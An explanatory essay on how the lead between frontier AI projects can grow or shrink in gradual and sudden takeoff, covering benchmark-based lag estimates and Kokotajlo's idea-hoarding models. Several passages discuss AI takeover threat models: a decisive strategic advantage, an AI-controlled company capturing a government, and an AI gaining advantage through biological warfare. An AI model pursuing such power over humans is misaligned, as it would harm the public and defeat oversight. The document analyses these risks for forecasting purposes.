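# How the Lead Between Frontier AI Projects Grows or Shrinks in Gradual and Sudden AI Takeoff

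## Takeoff, leads and the argument that no project can pull far ahead

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from being roughly as useful as humans in research to being far more useful. Researchers who study the risks and politics of advanced AI have argued since at least 2008 about what a takeoff would look like, and much of the argument concerns who would end up with the most power. If one developer finished a takeoff far enough ahead of the others, it or the AI it had built might be able to dictate terms to the rest of the world. If several developers finished at about the same time, each would limit what the others could do. Which outcome is more likely depends on how far ahead the leading developer is when progress speeds up, and on whether its lead then grows or shrinks.

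The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) set much of the vocabulary, called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), Kaj Sotala quotes his definition of this as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The definition concerns only ability, so whoever held such an advantage might be too cautious or scrupulous to use it, or might try and fail.

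### What a lead is

A project is any company, state programme or merged group that develops frontier AI (the most capable AI of its day) under single control. Two laboratories that publish their findings and hire each other's staff are still separate projects, but they would count as one if they shared their models under a single board.

One project's lead over another can be measured as a distance or as a time. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, illustrates the difference with two cars in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). The cars are identical and accelerate up a motorway ramp, the second three seconds behind the first. Suppose both speed up by 3 metres per second every second. Five seconds after the first car sets off, it is 31.5 metres ahead, and after ten seconds it is 76.5 metres ahead, but the second car always passes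 each point on the ramp exactly three seconds after the first.

The metres correspond to the capability lead, which is how much better the leader's systems are than the follower's at the same moment. The seconds correspond to the clock-time lead, which is how long the follower needs to reach what the leader has today. If L(t) and F(t) are the capabilities of leader and follower at time t, the capability lead is L(t) − F(t), and the clock-time lead is the delay τ for which F(t + τ) = L(t). One lead can grow while the other shrinks. A gap of thirty metres between cars takes twenty seconds to cover in a traffic jam moving at 1.5 metres per second, but one second on an open motorway at 30 metres per second.

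Anyone who quotes a clock-time lead is forecasting how fast the follower will progress. People can observe only how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. The two numbers are the same if the follower retraces the leader's path at a constant delay, as the second car does, but they differ if the follower is about to speed up or stall.

### Three questions inside "soft versus hard"

Writers on takeoff usually classify scenarios as soft or hard, or as slow or fast. These labels conflate three questions: how fast progress is, whether it comes in jumps, and how many projects share it.

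Takeoff speed has at least two definitions, which Matthew Barnett collected in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020). Bostrom measures the time from a roughly human-level system to one vastly more intelligent than all of humanity together. He calls a takeoff fast if that takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses the growth of the world economy instead. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, so Christiano's "slow" takeoff would already be an economic upheaval, and it could easily count as moderate by Bostrom's definition. The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*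 proposes replacing "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard".

Barnett takes his definition of a discontinuity, or sudden jump, from Katja Grace, who studies the history of technological progress. A discontinuity occurs when one advance pushes some measure of progress well above what past progress would have led people to expect. Its size is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the old rate. If a measure has been rising by two points a year and a new system adds twenty at once, that is a ten-year discontinuity. Applying the definition takes judgement, because the result depends on which past period one extrapolates from. Technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than in the century before, so a forecaster who extended the eighteenth-century trend would have badly underestimated progress in the nineteenth.

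AI progress can be fast even without sudden jumps. Scott Alexander makes this point in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, using a model by the researcher Tom Davidson. In the model, progress is continuous, but AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. A government that needed four years to pass a law would not finish until this transition was over.

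To describe how widely progress is shared among projects, Barnett uses a scale from the work of Eric Drexler, who expects AI to arrive as many specialised services. The scale runs from the entire world working to improve a system to a single system improving only itself, with almost nothing from outside. Most of the disagreement about leads is about where on this scale a takeoff would fall, and the speed of progress does not settle it. For example, the economist Robin Hanson has argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double within months, but he expects the growth to be broad.

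A takeoff can also start gradually and then become sudden. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, an entry in a personal research wiki, describes a path that is gradual until AI comes close to human-level general intelligence and sudden once it crosses some threshold. On that path, a long record of smooth progress would be good evidence about progress up to the threshold but poor evidence about what happens afterward.

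### The early dispute

Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, using the word "foom" for a sudden, local takeoff. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a reference page on the exchange, also lists a live debate in June 2011 and a 2014 post by Hanson. In the book of the debate, the two mostly alternate chapters.

Yudkowsky expected a single AI to quickly become too competent for the world to control. He proposed that this would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and the improved version is better at making the next improvement, though he later suggested that the outcome did not depend on this mechanism. Hanson objected that capabilities were unlikely to grow so unevenly between projects. He saw AI as an input to the economy, like electricity, and doubted that it would arrive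 as one invention at one moment. Bostrom's view was closer to Yudkowsky's. He argued that in a takeoff of hours or days, nobody outside would have time to react, so events inside one project could decide the outcome.

Christiano took over as the leading gradualist with his 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. The two camps are closer than their labels suggest. Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third. In a 2014 comment in Katja Grace's reading group *Superintelligence 7*, Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He therefore disagreed with Bostrom mainly about how likely a rapid jump was, and much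 less about what it would do.

### The argument against a runaway leader

Many people concluded from the gradualist picture that no project will ever be far ahead in a gradual takeoff. The fullest short statement of this argument is in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019), which argues against it. Kokotajlo was paraphrasing what he had heard "on several occasions" from people who often cited Christiano in support. The argument rests on five assumptions, including one added here from Kokotajlo's own discussion of what might force a leader to share.

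1. Progress has no large jumps. The leader's next system is then a modest improvement on its last one, and rivals who were close behind before its release are still close behind after it. The proponents' ground for this is historical: discontinuous leaps in technology are very rare.

2. No project out-innovates the rest of the world. One company employs a small fraction of the people and money that go into research. In the reading group Christiano considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars and pointed out that a thousandfold rise in its productivity would still leave it smaller than the world's militaries. A ten-thousandfold rise would bring it to a modest fraction of world output.

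3. Discoveries spread quickly, through trade, publication, staff moves, imitation and theft. Kokotajlo recalls that England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, and that spies and entrepreneurs got the blueprints and the expertise past the customs officials anyway. He doubts that the case carries over to AI, because a whole economy leaks far more than one company does.

4. Projects must sell to stay funded. Sales pay for the next round of research, and they also put the technology where others can study and copy it. A project that keeps everything to itself gives up the income, and projects that did sell may then overtake it. Kokotajlo's answer is that rich parent companies, investors or governments can carry a project for years.

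5. Rivals or coalitions can check the leader. Other projects will have AI that is only slightly weaker, and they can combine. States can also act directly. Christiano thought it much likelier that others would seize a dominant firm's assets by force than that the firm would start taking the world's resources without serious repercussions.

The second assumption is the easiest to believe and perhaps the least important. A leader only has to stay ahead of the next project. It doesn't have to produce more than everyone else combined, because it can use everything the others publish and add the work it keeps to itself. Showing that no company accounts for half of the world's AI research therefore doesn't establish how large the lead is.

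Assumptions 1 to 4 are meant to keep the lead short, and the fifth is meant to make a short lead harmless. In Issawiki's reconstruction of Christiano's reasoning, the runners-up have AI almost as good as the leader's, so they can fight back with some success, and they soon reach the leader's current level, though the leader has moved further on by then. This argument is about the lead in clock time. The lead in capability can keep growing, like the distance between the cars, as long as the delay is too short for the leader to do anything irreversible with it.

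Whether a brief delay is harmless depends on what the leader could do in the meantime. Sotala's essay most directly challenges the claim that it is harmless. He argues that a hard takeoff would be sufficient but not necessary for a rapid decisive advantage. If attack is easier than defence in some crucial field, a small edge there may be enough. His example is an AI whose capability in biological warfare exceeds the world's ability to defend against it. The AI would also need to be able to rebuild afterwards, since it gains little by destroying an economy that supplies its electricity. If Sotala is right, assumption 5 can fail even if the other four hold.

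Kokotajlo quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major world power could pull ahead of others technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would tend to happen over shorter periods as progress accelerates. Christiano was sceptical that smaller entities, such as companies, could pull ahead in this way. Kokotajlo replied that small entities often gain control of large ones. He had in mind a company, probably already controlled by its own AI systems, capturing the United States government through technologically enhanced lobbying and activism, without ever fighting it. Christiano's concession makes the argument that no project can pull far ahead narrower than its usual wording. It applies to companies that remain separate from states, and may not cover a nationalised or state-backed project.

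Kokotajlo's 2019 essay disputed the conclusion that no project can pull far ahead, even in a gradual takeoff. He accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He still put the chance that a single project or AI would at some point be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more. He thought a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered them, so a lead of three years should be enough at 10 times the pace, and about four months at 100 times. He also argued that leads of that length are not unusual among technology projects. He called this an argument by analogy and said he was not very confident in it. He later withdrew a central step, the claim that a leader could probably hold such a lead through several years of takeoff, because he had confused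 a lead in hoarded discoveries with a lead in clock time. In the comments on his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that the corrected argument comes close to the opposite conclusion, because there is a strong automatic force against a decisive advantage wherever many projects share the takeoff. He continued to hold that a gradual takeoff can produce a decisive advantage.

Neither the five assumptions nor Kokotajlo's 30% can therefore replace an estimate of a particular lead. Anyone making such an estimate has to measure today's lead, in capability and in months, and then project it through a takeoff, separately for gradual progress, a sudden jump and AI research done by AI systems. They then have to adjust each projection for theft and leaks, for what the leader sells or withholds and who funds it, and for governments that merge projects, take them over, restrict their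 chips or order them to pause. Finally, they have to compare the remaining lead with the lead that would be decisive against the leader's rivals at that time.

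## Measuring the lead that exists today

Outsiders can compare only the models that developers have released, so every published figure for a lead compares products. Some analysts count the time between the release of a leading model and the release of a rival that matches it. Others put all models on a combined index and subtract one score from another. Press reports often give the percentage by which one model's score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) falls short of another's. Only the release dates give a lead in months without further assumptions, though they too must be interpreted with care.

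### Matching a follower to an older leader

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one that works through a problem in many written steps before it answers). The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. The essay *How far behind are open models?* uses this pair as its example and counts a gap of 4.3 months. But OpenAI had released the full version of o1 in mid-December, and R1 scored higher than o1-preview and lower than o1 on the index described below. DeepSeek was therefore between five weeks and 4.3 months behind OpenAI's releases. Most lags have a range like this, because a follower's model usually scores between two of the leader's.

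The same essay considers which date to assign to such a gap. The gap measures how old the capability was when DeepSeek reached it if we date it to January 2025, and how long OpenAI's advantage would last if we date it to September 2024. For today's best models, only the first, backward-looking figure exists. It is smallest on the day the follower releases a model and grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better one.

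Luck on a test can also bias the dates. The first model to cross a threshold tends to be one that happened to do well on that test, which the essay calls a winner's-curse bias. Testers usually run more closed models (whose developers keep the weights private) than open ones, so closed models get more chances at a lucky early crossing, and the measured gap may be somewhat too long.

### From index points to months

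Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It sets the scale by fixing the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and that of GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen at a roughly steady 14 points a year. Models without this kind of reasoning improved by only 6 points a year.

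A gap in points becomes a gap in months if one divides it by the yearly gain:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year

If the frontier gains 15 points a year, a 6-point gap is a lead of 12 × 6 ÷ 15 = 4.8 months. At 14 points a year the lead is 5.1 months, and at the older pace of 6 points a year it would be a year. Like any clock-time lead, these figures are forecasts, and they assume the follower will improve as fast as the frontier has.

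The scores are also uncertain. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Three points in either direction is nearly three months of progress at the current rate, so a one-month lag on this index means very little.

### Company against company

Seventeen models took first place in Epoch AI's scores between 29 February 2024 and 9 June 2026, and the median leader stayed there for about seven weeks. Before that, GPT-4 had led for fifty weeks, a record according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

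The lead changed companies less often than the seven-week figure suggests, because eight of the 17 models replaced one from the same company. The lead passed between companies nine times, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and OpenAI held it for about 80% of the period. OpenAI's longest unbroken run lasted seven months, from the release of o3 in April 2025 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. The length of that run depended on a small difference in scores. If Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had scored 0.15 of a point higher, it would have matched o3 after less than three months.

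As of mid-August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were too close on the index to tell which was ahead. Claude Fable 5 led OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.5 Pro, by 0.8 of a point, or about three weeks, and the intervals around the two scores overlapped almost completely. The other large developers were several months back. The table below shows their lags, calculated from the same scores. The last column gives a shorter and a longer lag for each developer. The shorter lag is measured from the release of the first model that scored at least as high as the follower's model, and the longer one from the release of the latest record-holder that the follower's model beat.

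| Developer | Best model by mid-August 2026 | ECI | Points behind Claude Fable 5 | Those points in months, at 14 a year | Months behind by release dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3, 16 July | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Google (US) | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 13 August | 157.1 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 5.3 to 6.2 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max, 2 August | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 4.9 to 5.8 |
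| xAI (US) | Grok 4.6, 12 August | 156.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 6.2 to 8.0 |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4 Pro 0813, 13 August | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 6.2 to 8.0 |
| Meta (US) | Muse Spark 1.2, 5 August | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 5.9 to 7.8 |

Small differences in score can change these dates considerably. Alibaba's and xAI's models scored about a quarter of a point apart, but an older OpenAI model scored between them, which accounts for most of the difference in their lags. Google could probably build a stronger model than its lag suggests, since Flash is its line of smaller models. With those reservations, American companies outside the top two were about as far behind as the best Chinese ones.

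### Open models and Chinese models

Most published lags are between groups of developers. One common comparison is between closed models and open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Another is between the United States and China. These comparisons overlap only partly. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but Alibaba keeps some of its models closed, and OpenAI has released open-weight ones.

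The open-weight lag used to be much longer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a separate benchmark, WeirdML, finds that open developers took more than a year to match GPT-4's capability, with a Llama model from Meta. Measured on the ECI, the delay was 16 months. By October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months, or 7 points, and its estimate for the period since January 2026 was four months, or 8 points.

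These pairs of numbers do not match at the frontier's usual pace. At 14 points a year, eight points would be nearly seven months of progress. Part of the difference may arise because the leader advances in steps, so that the first closed model to reach a given level often overshoots it and makes the lag by dates look short. Anyone who quotes the four months should know that the gap in points from the same analysis suggests a longer lag.

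Epoch AI found that from 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. On the later scores, China's gap was about 3 points when R1 appeared in January 2025, 10.7 points in late April 2026, just after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and 5.2 points in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Because the gap halved in under three months mainly due to one release, a fall over a few months is weak evidence that China is steadily catching up.

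A national lag is also a poor measure of any single project's position. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Chinese capability as spread over dozens of companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai each held the highest Chinese score on the ECI at some point between January 2025 and July 2026. The figures for China track whichever Chinese company is ahead at the time, so a given Chinese company is usually further behind than the national lag. The American lead is likewise a composite of several companies' results, and would belong to one project only if those companies merged.

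Several of the most careful recent measurements cover only cyber capabilities, meaning skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software and networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them 4 to 7 months behind closed models, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, which range in difficulty from what a technically minded novice could do to what needs an expert, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on these tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

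The longer lag comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one, a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier. AISI gives these tests less weight because it has fewer of them, and because a model with the necessary cyber skills may still stall if it plans poorly over long tasks. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimates the open models. But AISI warned that the lag of 4 to 7 months did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jumps made by two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. A lag measured in months cannot reflect a jump by the leader until followers have had time to try to match it.

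Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a later figure, at the upper end of AISI's range. On a cyber version of the ECI, GLM-5.3, the successor to the model AISI tested, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates this result to 16 October 2026 and also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning, in which models interpret photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly. The lag of open-weight models may have widened after the jumps of April, as AISI thought possible, but the two cyber figures come from tests too different to establish this.

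### A 3% gap and a nine-month gap in the same autumn

News reports in the autumn of 2026 gave conflicting accounts of whether China was catching up with the United States in AI. According to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, a report of 5 October by Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, put the American lead at 15% early in the year, 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that China's lag of three to six months might grow to nine.

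Lea's 3% comes from LiveBench, a benchmark on which DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or about 3%. DeepSeek ranked sixth, so five models sat above it within those 2.3 points. Such crowding would be expected on a nearly saturated benchmark, where the best models already solve most of its tasks and the remaining ones separate them poorly. The relative gap is larger when measured by points lost. DeepSeek lost 18.9 points out of 100, about 14% more than the 16.6 Anthropic lost.

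A percentage also has no unit of time. Suppose the best LiveBench score were now rising by only 3 points a year because little room is left. A gap of 2.3 points would then take about nine months to close, and the 3% and the nine months would describe the same lead. (The 3 points a year are invented for the example.)

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging every generation of models by one fixed set of benchmarks, since a test that separated the models of 2024 well may barely separate those of 2026. Their impression is that open models are making real progress. They think nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that earned Anthropic its revenue.

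Newer and harder tests show a much larger gap. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models across many benchmarks, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. That gap of 28% is nine times Lea's. But Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the weeks before that report, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the benchmarks it added, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 60 and GLM-5.2 scored 51. Those scores come from a different version of the index, so the growth from 9 points to 18 doesn't show that the lead doubled.

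The ECI has the same problem on a smaller scale. In the data that Epoch AI used in May, GPT-5.5 Pro was 7.8 points ahead of Kimi K2.6. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September, the lead was 10.7 points. Neither model had a new release in between. The revised scores alone added about two and a half months to the gap.

Even on a single date, two respectable indexes can disagree by months about how far a model lags. Using the Artificial Analysis index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched GLM-5.2 to a closed model 3.4 months older. On the ECI, the first closed model to outscore it was almost seven months older. The post *how far do open weights trail the frontier* had already found that the two indexes give diverging histories of the lag. It preferred the ECI because that index uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing that jointly estimates the difficulty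 of tests and the ability of test-takers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation gave no date in its overall judgement of GLM-5.2's cyber skills, but thought it was probably the strongest open-weight model in that field at its release, though significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

Developers can also tune a model to the tests it will face, which raises its score more than it raises its general ability. Z.ai's published results for GLM-5.3 are consistent with this. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, just above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, where a model has to build working attacks, it scored 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0%. The same pattern could also arise because CyberGym is saturated, since three leading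 models scored within a point of each other on it, or because finding a vulnerability and exploiting it are different skills. Someone who saw only the CyberGym scores would conclude that there was no lead. They could have drawn the same conclusion in July, when, as NDTV reported, Kimi K3 went to the top of the coding leaderboard of Arena, a popular ranking site. On the ECI, Kimi K3 was more than four months behind.

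The November figures need correcting in the other direction. Tom's Hardware attributed to Epoch AI a gap of six to seven months "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The source is almost certainly Barry's Epoch finding, which gives the same number of months for the same model but covers only cyber capabilities. That finding matches GLM-5.3 to the closed frontier of half a year earlier, and its headline result does not mention Opus 5.5. The nine-month figure is a projection. Tom's Hardware started from a September estimate of three to six months by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which its article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* had reduced to four. It then assumed that chip controls and tighter defences against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, would slow Chinese developers further. This may well happen,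 but nobody had measured a general nine-month lag.

Four to seven months therefore seems a fair working range for the visible lag of the best Chinese or open-weight model in late 2026. General indexes dated by release better support the lower half of that range, while cyber tests and gaps in points better support the upper half.

### Correcting for unreleased models

A lead in released models equals a lead in what projects actually have only if both sides wait equally long before release. Suppose the leader finishes a model and releases it after a delay of D months, and the follower later finishes an equally good one and releases it after a delay of d months. The visible lag runs from one release to the other. The true lead runs from one completion to the other, so

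true lead = visible lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay

If the visible lag is six months, and the leader waits three months to release a model while the follower waits one, the true lead is 6 + 3 − 1 = 8 months. If both wait three months, the true lead equals the visible lag. If the follower waits longer than the leader, the true lead is shorter than the visible lag.

For the question of who pulls ahead, a model should count as finished when the project's own researchers can start working with it, which may be before its last safety tests or final round of tuning for customers. The formula should also use the delays for the particular models being compared, because the same company may hold one model for months and release the next immediately.

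Public evidence on these delays is thin. For some models, the tables behind Epoch AI's open-weight comparison give both a date of first publication and a date of release. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 3.8 months later. It must have had some version of the model before the announcement, although the version it released may have been better than the one it showed in December. For most models the two dates are the same, so an outsider can't learn from them how long the developer had the model in-house. The same data include tests of a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 and an entry for a Google system, AI Co-Mathematician, marked as unreleased. These entries confirm that developers have working systems the public cannot use, but they don't show when the systems were completed.

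For followers, there is even less. Epoch AI's data on China show that Alibaba made Qwen3-Max public on 5 September 2025 and released it 19 days later. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and, according to AISI, planned to publish the weights at the end of the month. Dating the model by the release of its weights would overstate Moonshot's lag by about two weeks, because Moonshot already had the model.

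Kimi K3's visible lag was 4.4 months at the short end. If the American leader had waited 3.8 months, as OpenAI did with o3, and Moonshot had waited 0.6 months, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max, the true lead would have been 4.4 + 3.8 − 0.6 = 7.6 months. There is no particular reason to think those delays applied to these models, so this only indicates how large the correction could be.

The correction could change whether Anthropic or OpenAI is ahead. Anthropic's visible lead in August was about three weeks. If OpenAI had been holding back its next model for a month longer than Anthropic had, OpenAI would have been ahead, and no one could have told from the published scores.

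## Projecting a lead when everyone speeds up

At today's pace of progress, the best Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months. If the whole field sped up, a follower might make the same progress in weeks, or the leader might get further ahead. Kokotajlo's 2019 essay includes a small model of this process. He revised the model in 2021 after noticing that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

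### Why the leader need not out-innovate the world

Kokotajlo imagines several projects that discover ideas and can publish or hoard each one. Each project can use all the published ideas and the ones it has hoarded itself. In the 2021 version, a project discovers new ideas at a rate proportional to the number it can already use, and it may also rediscover ideas that others are hoarding.

Suppose ten projects share 1,000 published ideas. The leader keeps another 100 secret, and each of its nine rivals keeps 90 secret. The rivals' secret ideas total 810, more than eight times the leader's, but each rival can use only 1,090 ideas, while the leader can use 1,100. Because the leader has slightly more to work with, it will also discover slightly more next year. The gap will therefore widen even though Assumption 2, that no project out-innovates the rest of the world, is true in this example.

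The rivals could overtake the leader by pooling their hoards. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder to organise than a trade bloc, because he believed AI research depends mostly on a few very able people talking face to face. He added that a coalition that managed it would in effect be another project.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in months

The 2019 essay sketches a takeoff in which the leader starts one year ahead. Spying, leaks and sales cut the lead to six months halfway through, but by then six months bring as much progress as many years did during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo put the figure at 15 to 150 years, though his own assumption that progress is 10 to 100 times as fast gives 5 to 50. The sketch assumes that a growing hoard of ideas preserves the lead in years. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that it may not, because if everyone innovates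 ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

Whether the lead in time shrinks depends on what makes the projects speed up. Suppose every project hoards all its ideas, so its growth depends only on its own stock. If each stock doubles every year, and the leader has 200 ideas while the follower has 100, the follower will have 200 in a year, so the lead is one year. After three years, the leader has 1,600 ideas and the follower has 800. The gap has grown from 100 ideas to 800, but the follower still needs one year to reach the leader's current level.

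The follower repeats the leader's path at a fixed delay as long as every project with a given stock grows in the same way, even without the doubling. A commenter on the *Review* asked what would change if ideas became harder to find as a field advances. The lead in time would stay the same, because both projects would slow down at the same stage, the follower one year after the leader.

Now suppose that something outside the projects speeds them all up on the same day. It might be a much cheaper chip or a research tool that anyone can buy. Let L and F be the stocks of leader and follower, r their growth rate before the change, and s the factor by which they speed up. The logarithmic gap between them is

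D = ln(L ÷ F)

Both stocks now grow at the rate r × s, so their ratio stays the same, and so does D. The follower reaches the leader's present level after a time τ for which e^(r × s × τ) = L ÷ F. Taking logarithms gives

time lead = D ÷ (r × s)

With yearly doubling, r is ln 2, or about 0.69. A leader with twice the follower's stock also has a D of about 0.69, so without any speed-up the lead is one year. The lead falls to 1.2 months at s = 10 and to less than four days at s = 100.

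The two cases differ in when the follower gets the boost. A cheaper chip reaches both projects on the same date, while the follower is still behind. If projects instead sped up tenfold only on reaching a certain stock of ideas, the follower would speed up a year after the leader, and the lead would remain one year. Help from a project's own unreleased AI would work more like this, since the project has to build that AI first.

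In the 2019 sketch, speeding up every project tenfold would cut the one-year lead to 1.2 months, even if no ideas leaked. The leader would still be ahead by as much progress as a year used to bring, which matters if power depends on a project's lead in capability rather than in time.

### When most new ideas are public

Real projects keep some ideas secret and publish others. The *Review* considers a leader that discovers 10% of its ideas in-house and takes the other 90% from public sources. Public ideas then supply nine tenths of the leader's acceleration, and they accelerate the project behind it by the same amount.

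Let p be the number of public ideas that arrive each year, and let a be the rate at which each project's existing ideas lead it to new ones in-house. Then

dL/dt = aL + p and dF/dt = aF + p

If one subtracts the second equation from the first, the public ideas cancel out:

d(L − F)/dt = a(L − F)

The gap in ideas therefore grows only at the rate a, however many ideas the rest of the world publishes. If the leader's stock doubles every year and a tenth of that growth comes from in-house work, a is a tenth of ln 2. Starting again from 200 and 100 ideas gives these results:

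| | Leader's ideas | Follower's ideas | Gap in ideas | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 100 | 100 | 7.3 months |
| After three years | 1,600 | 1,477 | 123 | 1.3 months |

The lead starts at 7.3 months instead of twelve because the public ideas also help the follower. Over three years it grows by about a quarter when measured in ideas but shrinks by more than four fifths when measured in time. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. A leader attracts talent and investment, collects more data from its users, and can lobby for rules that keep competitors out, but he thought these advantages would have to be very strong to offset the effect.

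The lead shrinks this much only if the follower does secret research as productively as the leader. If the leader hoards the tenth of its new ideas that it makes itself, while the follower publishes everything it finds, the follower never gets the hoarded ideas. Its stock of ideas settles at about 90% of the leader's, and the lead settles at 1.8 months. If the leader instead makes and hoards 30% of its new ideas, the lead settles at about six months. But if the follower also hoards and is equally productive, even that larger share would not stop the lead from falling from 7.8 months to two in three years.

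Even after his correction, Kokotajlo thought that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. Under the model, a lasting lead is plausible for such a company only if its nearest rival has no comparable hoard. A tenfold speed-up shared by both would still divide that lead by ten.

### Unequal compute and shared algorithms

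Outsiders can roughly estimate a company's compute (the computing power available to it), but nobody can count its ideas. Better algorithms and data let a project reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. A method that halves the compute needed for a given capability doubles effective compute.

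Rising efficiency helps large and small projects at the same time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects. The access effect is that a given capability gets cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys a better model every year. Small projects can therefore reproduce last year's best model while the largest spenders train a better one, so the spread of old capabilities doesn't by itself end a lead.

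The length of the lag follows from the same reasoning as before. Suppose two projects use the same algorithms, but the leader has more compute, and the effective compute of both grows by the same factor each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its effective compute has grown by the ratio between them:

lag in years = ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

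The lag is again D ÷ r, with effective compute in place of ideas. If the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the lag is ln 10 ÷ ln 15 = 2.30 ÷ 2.71 = 0.85 years, or about ten months.

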